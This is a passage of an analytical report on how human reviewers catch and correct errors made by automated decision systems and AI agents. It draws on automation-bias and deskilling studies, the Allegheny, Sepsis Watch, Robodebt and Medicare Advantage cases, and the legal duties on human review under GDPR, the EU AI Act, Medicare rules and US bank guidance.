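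Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians' answers influenced the model, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had the clinician's answers, compared with 3% when it went first. A reviewer who types her opinion into the agent's chat and then asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same opinion back. The bank should store her first judgement where the agent cannot read it.

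### Warnings from other models

Another remedy is to tell reviewers which recommendations to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of ratings from three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

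The physicians received both aids together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. A traffic light should work best on errors that another model can detect from the same information. Three models reading the charity's file would all find a match and no licence, and would probably mark the refusal green. That could make the reviewer less likely to make a phone call.

### Seeded test cases

Firms could test their reviewers the way researchers do, by planting errors in AI advice. A manager would add a few cases with known answers to the reviewers' normal work and count how many wrong recommendations they catch. The research trials show that planted errors can expose overreliance, but not that repeating the exercise reduces it.

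A useful test case for a bank would need an answer that isn't in the file. The manager could take an old payment with a valid licence, remove the licence from the file, and arrange for the relationship manager to confirm to anyone who asks that the licence exists. A reviewer who only rereads the file would fail. If the test were instead a simple misreading of the list, reviewers could pass without learning to call anyone.

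Seeding also takes time to produce a reliable result. Suppose each reviewer gets five test cases a month, which take 4.5 hours at 54 minutes each. After a year, a reviewer who has caught 42 of 60 errors has a success rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Five cases from a single month would reveal almost nothing about her success rate. In the physician trials, half of the recommendations contained planted errors, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who meets one error in 50.

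### Skill loss and the colonoscopy studies

Catching errors also requires a skill that reviewers may lose if the agent does most of the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the clinics used the software for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. For examinations without AI, the researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

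The share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Critics have offered other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. The real increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits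 instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about the study.

Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting decline in polyp detection in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because the numbers were limited, the study could have missed a modest decline.

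The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the software has gone. If so, a bank has more reason to worry about the Polish result, because its reviewers would keep using the agent every day. Neither study lasted long enough to measure effects over a career.

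Losing some skills may also be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps can give more to other parts of the examination. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider the loss of skill unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the system is absent or wrong. They recommend regularly working with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it. These proposals are sensible, but they are not trial results.

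### How juniors learn without routine cases

A new reviewer may never acquire the skill that an experienced one can lose. Most compliance officers learn what is normal from routine payments, but these are the first work a bank would give to an AI agent, so a junior who joined afterwards would start with the exceptions.

Direct evidence on this is thin and comes mainly from medicine. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using the software and 39.5% with it. After the researchers removed it, the rate was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from the original rate once they adjusted for changes in the patients. The software helped these doctors while they used it but did not clearly teach them anything. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so a small lasting benefit is possible.

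In a more hopeful result from Poland, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors. In emergency medicine, teachers fear that trainees will accept a fluent answer before considering alternatives, but *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces much of this concern to opinion papers and surveys.

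Detecting a polyp is also a narrower skill than deciding whether a rule fits a case. Software that draws a box around a growth shows a trainee exactly what to look at. When an AI agent refuses a payment, a junior officer sees the outcome but not the phone calls a senior colleague would have made. If that colleague no longer handles ordinary payments, the junior officer can't overhear such calls either.

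A bank can keep some routine work for people. If each of the three reviewers decided 20 randomly chosen ordinary cases a month without the agent, at 54 minutes each, this would take each reviewer 18 hours, or 12% of her time. With 500 escalations a month, the time available for each escalation would fall from 54 minutes to about 47.5. The 60 ordinary cases could also serve as a random audit if the reviewers asked customers for missing documents. Juniors could sit beside a senior colleague for some of these cases and listen to the calls.

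## What happens when staff contradict the system

A reviewer who rings the charity and confirms its licence has learned something useful, but the payment is still blocked. Somebody with the authority to release it has to accept what she found. The bank will also go on refusing other licensed charities until somebody changes the rule or the agent's instructions. A correction has to get through five steps:

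1. Somebody notices that the system's result is wrong.
2. That person speaks up.
3. The people who hear the objection believe it.
4. One of them changes the decision before it does harm.
5. The organisation changes the rule or the system, so that later cases come out right.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of corrections would get through all of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The last step matters most when a system handles many cases. If a reviewer overturns the refusal of one licensed payment among the 10,000 with identical records, the other 199 licensed payments are still refused.

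### Allegheny County: wrong scores, but the right data within reach

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20, using public records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

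The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. It would have been unethical to set this up as an experiment, because it would have meant giving workers false scores about children who might be in danger.

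The workers took the tool seriously. Among cases that would have earned the mandatory label, they sent 58% for investigation before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. But they still used their own judgement. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, and for only 15% of the others. In cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the workers' decisions hardly depended on the displayed score, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points.

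Workers were less successful with false alarms. They sent 66% of all cases with the "mandatory" label for investigation, and 57% of the cases that had the label by mistake, though some of the investigations in this second group may have been justified on other grounds. Below the highest scores, workers showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high. This imbalance is understandable, since missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, and workers had to persuade a supervisor before closing a labelled case.

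The workers' knowledge may not have been tacit. They could look up the correct family history in the county's database, and they knew what the caller had said. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to this information and the workers' experience of screening calls before the tool existed were key reasons for the result. They leave open whether workers who started later would do as well. The study is therefore better evidence for letting staff see the original data than for the value of intuition. The researchers also judged the workers mainly against the model's corrected score, which is only an estimate of the risk to a child.

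In many of these cases, the correction reached the fourth step, but the fifth took longer. Workers apparently corrected one case after another without anyone realising that the errors had a common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but they also warn that workers who trusted the display might have stopped opening the original files. A simpler safeguard would be to recalculate a sample of scores every week and compare them with those that staff saw, which doesn't require anyone to suspect a fault.

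### Duke: a warning that the nurse could not explain

At Duke's hospital, software called Sepsis Watch identified patients at risk, and a rapid response nurse had to phone the doctor in charge and persuade them that the patient might need attention. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the system had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro struggled to explain. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she said.

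The third step in the path, being believed, was therefore the weakest. The nurse ranked below the doctor, had not seen the patient and could not give a reason. She also could not order the treatment herself. She and her colleagues compensated by using what they knew about when and how to call, and they developed new routines that made the alerts more acceptable. Elish and Watkins call this repair work. It happened over a long period, and PS News reports that their study lasted two years.

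The software could calculate a risk from the patient's chart that a busy doctor had overlooked, but it had no access to what the doctor saw at the bedside. A doctor who dismissed an alert might therefore have been correcting the system or only defending his rank. Unless developers could tell which, they would not know whether to change the model or the way nurses delivered its warnings.

Duke is an unusual case. In a paper on bringing the tool into routine care, Sendak, a doctor at the university's innovation institute, describes successful uses of machine learning in ordinary clinical work as "exceedingly rare". The health system's leaders assembled a team of statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians for the project in 2016, so the nurses were working with an organisation that wanted the tool to succeed. Elish was also close to that team, and co-wrote *The Human Body is a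 Black Box* with Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019). Her access helped her see work that outsiders would have missed, but she was not an independent evaluator of the tool. The hospital's continued use of Sepsis Watch is evidence that staff came to accept it, but not that fewer patients died.

### Robodebt: warnings that stopped nobody

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services designed it to look for overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on a calculation called income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The department began a pilot in April 2015.

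Income averaging took a person's yearly income, as reported to the tax office, and spread it evenly across the year. But entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student has no income for 13 fortnights, claims benefits, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and nobody earning A$1,000 can receive it, the calculation makes her appear to owe 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. In fact she owes nothing. (These amounts are invented and simpler than the real rules.)

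The record did not show when people had earned their money. Recipients and their employers knew, but the scheme required recipients to prove the department wrong. Someone who did not reply, or could not find payslips from five years earlier, could receive a debt based on average earnings. The missing dates were ordinary information, not tacit knowledge. The calculation would predictably fail for people with irregular earnings, since many people claim benefits because they are between jobs.

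Some officials had doubts before the scheme began. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, objected in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without any testing with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt time pressure to push it through. Other public servants told the Royal Commission that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

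The lawyers did not stop the scheme either. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, recounts that Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found that in-house legal teams at two departments were "compromised". In September 2017, when people were already questioning the legality of averaging, lawyers at the Department of Social Services asked for advice that would justify it instead of asking whether it was lawful. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality (The New Daily, 2023).

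Recipients, staff and critics had therefore completed the first two steps, but the process failed after that. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. By then, The New Daily reports, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. A settlement in 2020 came to A$1.2 billion. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

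Holmes explains in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that she had to reconstruct much of what happened from emails and briefing papers because direct evidence was so scarce. The written warnings failed to stop the scheme, but years later they helped establish who had known what. Staff who objected only in conversation left much less evidence, so there may have been more warnings than the Commission could document.

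Two of the robodebt inquiry's recommendations concern how errors are reported and corrected. It called for a new legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way for people to have decisions reviewed. It also recommended that senior staff spend time in front-line work, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Managers who have met a student with a false debt may be more willing to believe an employee who reports one.

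### Medicare Advantage: what plaintiffs allege and what officials have found

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They cover post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, which sells such plans, owns naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients.

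In November 2023, customers and the families of deceased customers sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers.

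The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes allegations against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs say that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and required employees to follow it or risk dismissal. They say that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time but soon receive another denial. They also accuse UnitedHealth of paying the few claims that reach the last stages of appeal so that no patient obtains a final ruling. If these allegations are true, a successful appeal gets one patient's bills paid for a while but changes nothing for other patients.

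No court has found that the allegation is true. Judge John Tunheim had to assume that the facts in the complaint were correct when he decided which claims could continue. He dismissed five of the seven because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, and let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and the remaining dispute is whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could win on that point even if the program's predictions were accurate.

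UnitedHealth has narrowed its account. According to the 2025 opinion, it denied using nH Predict at all. A year later, it argued that it had not used the program before July 2019 and that the program does not make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, left that question for a later stage. It also required UnitedHealth to hand over records on its internal AI Review Board and on how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend post-acute care. Those records could show whether employees who disagreed with the program were punished. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

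Official findings address slightly different questions. The March order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suspicious but does not establish the cause. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients or their care providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. naviHealth handled half of all the requests, and the insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed.

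Of every 1,000 refusals, about 180 led to an appeal, and insurers reversed 171 of those. The other 820 went unchallenged. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the unchallenged refusals was probably lower than the 95% reversed on appeal. But if even a quarter of the 820 were mistakes, 205 would have gone uncorrected, more than the number corrected on appeal.

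A reversal also doesn't show what went wrong the first time. The appeal may have added something missing from the record, such as a doctor's explanation of why a patient could not manage stairs at home, in which case the remedy would be a better request form. Or someone may have read the original file more carefully, in which case the remedy would be a better first review. The inspector general asked the agency that runs Medicare to address whatever was failing in the initial reviews, but the agency did not say clearly whether it agreed.

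The lawsuit is still far from a verdict. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set that deadline and said that the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may slip. At a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to change its formal answer, moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October, and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (US District Court, 2026).

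Other insurers face similar claims. Humana also used naviHealth's program, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In August 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky let customers pursue claims against Humana for fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025), although the Minnesota court had dismissed an unjust enrichment claim. The Humana plaintiffs told the court in May 2026 that they needed more time before seeking class status, according to the US District Court's *Order* (2026). In a separate case over a different automated tool, Cigna customers want to represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

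### Authority, time, penalties and feedback

The four cases differ in who could change a decision, how much time they had, what consequences they faced for disagreeing with the system and whether anybody used their corrections to improve it.

| Case | Authority | Time | Cost of disagreeing | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Workers decided, but needed approval to close a labelled case | Enough to open the original data | A conversation with a supervisor | The county found and fixed the fault, but some time later |
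| Sepsis Watch | Nurses could persuade, and doctors decided | Nurses chose quiet moments to call | Friction with senior doctors | Nurses changed how they delivered alerts |
| Robodebt | Recipients had to supply proof, and objecting staff could not stop the scheme | Recipients had to find old payslips | Some staff felt silenced and left | The government dropped the method after more than four years |
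| Medicare Advantage | Patients could appeal, but staff allegedly could not depart from the prediction | Patients needed care while they appealed | Allegedly discipline or dismissal | Allegedly none, with new denials after successful appeals |

Allegheny's workers had the most favourable conditions, and their corrections were the most effective. That fits the idea that authority and access to data matter, but four cases from different fields cannot prove it. The workers also had years of experience, and most of the faulty scores were only slightly wrong.

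Requiring a supervisor's approval has mixed effects. It probably discouraged some Allegheny workers from closing cases wrongly labelled mandatory. But staff who can override a system unchecked may make its results worse, as did most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. A bank could ask reviewers to give a reason and a piece of evidence for each override, such as a copy of the licence, and let them act at once when they have it. It should ask the same of a reviewer who agrees with the agent after a customer has objected, because agreeing will otherwise always be less work.

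The time available to correct a decision depends on whom the delay harms. While a Robodebt dispute continued, the recipient had to deal with a debt collector. A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing facility has to find the money or go home, and if the patient falls there, winning the dispute later cannot undo the injury. The charity is in a similar position, because the bank loses little if it takes another week over the payment, but the clinic may run out of medicine. An organisation that wants timely corrections could set its deadlines by the harm to the person affected instead of by its own workload.

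The cases document the feedback step least well. An organisation can reverse hundreds of decisions while treating each reversal as a concession to one customer. Insurers in the inspector general's review did so on a large scale, whatever the reason for the original refusals. In the charity licence example, the bank should record the release as evidence about a rule and ask how many other customers have licences it has never seen.

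### The moral crumple zone

When a correction fails, the last person who could have made it often gets the blame. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a person can protect the system's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to the automation had only minutes to understand what was happening. They made serious errors, which became the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish argues that the design of the automation had helped put the pilots in a situation where such errors were likely. Bainbridge had warned decades earlier that automation could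 leave operators out of practice.

A bank reviewer with 13.5 minutes for each case could end up in the same position. The agent recommends a refusal, she has no time to ring anyone, and she signs. If the clinic runs out of medicine, the file shows that a person approved the decision. Her signature was supposed to protect the charity, but it mainly protects the bank and the company that sold it the agent. An article in the AI Incident Database about hospital tools describes nurses who watched "an imperfect product" become policy and then become their problem.

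The idea has limits, because people who had control can also claim to have been caught in the middle. Robodebt's senior officials and lawyers were not in a crumple zone in Elish's sense. They had access to legal advice and some power to act on it, and the Royal Commission was right to hold them responsible. Responsibility depends on how much information, time and authority a person had when the decision was made. If the bank had given its reviewer an hour, the charity's telephone number and the power to release the payment, it would be fair to blame her for not calling.

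Under Allegheny's approval rule, a worker who closed a labelled case had a supervisor's agreement on file, so the worker would not be the only one to answer for it if a child later came to harm. Sharing responsibility may make staff more willing to contradict a score, even though getting approval takes effort.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Robodebt and the Medicare lawsuits don't show that automated systems usually ignore corrections. Governments hold royal commissions into disasters, and people sue over decisions that hurt them, but a wrong debt that staff fix the same day doesn't lead to an inquiry. The cases that went better aren't a representative sample either. Duke's tool attracted researchers partly because it was ambitious, and Allegheny's fault is known because the county chose to be open about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such technical faults are not uncommon,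 but that openness about them is rare.

Unlike these four systems, which produced a score, an alert, a debt or an estimate, an AI agent can write a fluent explanation of its decision and answer questions about it. Questioning an agent may make its mistakes easier for staff to find, or its explanation may be so convincing that they never open the original file. Field evidence on language models does not yet settle this. Neither the Alibaba experiments nor NatWest's evaluation tracked exceptions to see whether staff corrections took effect.

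A regulated firm could collect that evidence itself. It could record, for every disagreement between a reviewer and the agent, what the reviewer had learned, who made the final decision, how long it took, how the case turned out and whether anybody changed the rule. It would also have to investigate a random sample of cases without disagreement, because otherwise it would miss mistakes that staff failed to notice or were afraid to mention.

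## What the law requires of exceptions and of human review

The law requires part of such a record. A regulated firm usually has to consider each customer's circumstances, treat similar customers alike, give a reason for its decision and keep evidence of it. These duties can conflict when an exception depends on something staff know but have not written down.

Suppose a manager at the bank gets one charity's payment released because he has known its director for ten years. He has considered the individual case, but another charity with the same licence and no friend at the bank is still waiting for its money, and the file contains no reason an inspector could check. If the bank instead refuses every payment without a licence on file, it treats everyone alike and can easily explain its decisions, but it also refuses charities that hold licences it has never seen.

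Most of these duties concern the grounds for the final decision, so a hunch can lawfully prompt an enquiry even when it could not justify that decision.

### Policies that leave room for exceptions

In English administrative law, a public body with a discretion may adopt a policy on how to use it, but may not apply the policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. Lawyers call this fettering its discretion. The leading case is British Oxygen v Board of Trade, decided by the House of Lords in 1970. The Board could give firms grants towards new equipment, and its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and it lost its case. Lord Reid held that a large authority may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided the authority is "always willing to listen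 to anyone with something new to say".

Lord Reid's test requires the authority to listen to people who come forward, but not to search for exceptions. A benefits office whose AI agent refused claims and gave claimants no way to send in a document would probably fail the test, however accurate the agent was. The office would probably pass if it invited every claimant to reply and somebody who read the replies could change the decision.

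The rule applies only where officials have discretion, so it does not let them waive an income limit fixed by statute. It binds a public authority that has discretion to grant sanctions licences, but not a private bank.

Officials can also break the law by following an unpublished policy. In Lumba v Home Secretary (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered foreign prisoners whom the Home Office had kept in detention after their sentences ended. The published policy had a presumption in favour of release, but between 2006 and 2008 officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly everyone. The court held that this was unlawful, partly because people need to know the real policy to argue their case under it. It awarded only £1 in damages, since the prisoners would have stayed in detention under the published policy too.

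Senior officials had chosen the policy in Lumba, so the case does not cover every habit staff pick up from one another. But the same objection applies to any unwritten practice that contradicts a published one, because customers cannot challenge a test they have not seen.

### A right to be an exception

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan proposed a stronger protection in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2023). Developers fit a data-driven rule, such as a credit score, to past cases and judge it by its average performance, so it can work well overall and still be wrong about a particular person. Under the proposed right, anyone about to make a harmful decision with such a rule would have to seriously consider whether the person affected is an exception.

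Cen and Raghavan argue that the more harm a decision could do, the more seriously the decision-maker should consider whether the person is an exception to the rule. As the potential harm rises, the decision needs more individualisation, meaning attention to the person's own circumstances, and less uncertainty about whether the rule is right in their case. They treat these as separate requirements because a rule can use a great deal of personal data and still predict badly for the person concerned. They do not claim that everyone is an exception.

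The right gives a decision-maker no way to find the exceptions. Because the 10,000 stopped payments in the earlier example have identical records, either all the customers are entitled to a closer look or none are. Reviewers who only reread the files will still refuse customers with valid licences. A duty to ask each customer for a licence would help those customers more and cost the bank less.

Cen and Raghavan put the burden on the decision-maker, which matters to a small charity that would not know it had a case to make. But the right they describe is only a proposal, and the instruments that already apply to firms and agencies differ widely in legal force.

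| Instrument | Legal force | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Medicare Advantage coverage rules | Binding on insurers | In force since January 2024 |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Not binding, but it interprets a binding statute | Final since January 2026 |
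| US bank guidance on model risk | Not binding | Current since April 2026, but excludes AI agents |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk | Not binding, but supervisors expect firms to follow them | Final, with phases starting in October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic finance | Neither a rule nor a supervisory expectation | Published in July 2026 |

### When a signature counts as a decision

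Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

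The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a firm could pay a clerk to sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency said it had not made the decision.

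SCHUFA concerned two separate companies. Where the review happens within one company, guidance from the EU's data protection authorities counts the reviewer's involvement only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten Britain's version of Article 22, and the test there is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

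It is hard to tell from decisions alone whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful. In the example of the 10,000 payments, a perfect reviewer would uphold 98% of the agent's refusals, and a reviewer who approved them all without looking would uphold 100%. Even the perfect reviewer would overturn nothing in about 13% of samples of 100 refusals (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). An inspector would need to know what each reviewer did before agreeing with the agent.

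Article 22 protects only living people, so a charity could not invoke it when a bank stops its payment, though an individual customer might be able to if the bank froze their account.

### Article 14 and the reviewer's awareness of bias

The EU AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. It applies strict duties to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or decide eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

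- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for a review or requires anyone to look outside the record. A reviewer could meet every requirement listed in Article 14 and still refuse a licensed payment because nobody had asked for the licence.

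The duty on automation bias is particularly weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether a law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk. Article 14 addresses the developer, but much of the bias comes from conditions the developer does not control, such as the reviewer's caseload. Awareness also seems to be insufficient, judging by the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

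These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), so some benefits offices could be among the last to comply.

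Sanctions screening is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not cover the bank's payment agent even after 2027.

### Individual patients and clinicians who can check the basis

US Medicare Advantage rules require an insurer deciding whether care is medically necessary to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. If the insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request on medical grounds, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision first.

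In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained how this applies to algorithms. An insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it cannot end the care based on that prediction alone and must assess the patient's condition at the time. The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern this kind of software.

The Medicare rule requires expert review only for refusals, which makes sense where a wrong refusal does most of the harm. A bank handling sanctions would have to adapt that design, because wrongly releasing a payment may be worse than wrongly blocking one. The Medicare rule also lists documents, so it protects a patient whose notes mention that she cannot climb the stairs at home, but it helps much less if nobody wrote that down.

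A 2016 US statute excludes software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so is not meant to rely primarily on it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency applies the criteria. The FDA issued it in early January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes that the guidance is not binding.

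Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently if the software is meant for time-critical decisions. Such software may therefore need regulation as a device. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", so developers have to guess which software counts. The principle would also be useful in banks, which should not count a reviewer's approval as a check if she had too little time to examine the recommendation.

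### What bank supervisors expect

US banks have less guidance on AI agents than one might expect. From 2011, supervisors asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", or criticism by informed people with enough influence to bring about changes. This applied to the model as a whole, not to each customer's case. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the old framework with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to comply with anti-money-laundering law, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

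Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance still covers simpler AI models, so it could apply to the software a US bank uses to match names against a sanctions list but not to the agent that decides what to do about a match. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* adds that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including agents.

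The law still applies to agents despite the exclusion. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives the example of Regulation B, which requires a lender to tell an applicant it has refused them and why, whatever technology it used. Sanctions law also applies in full. But US banks have no agreed account of what a competent reviewer of an agent's work should do.

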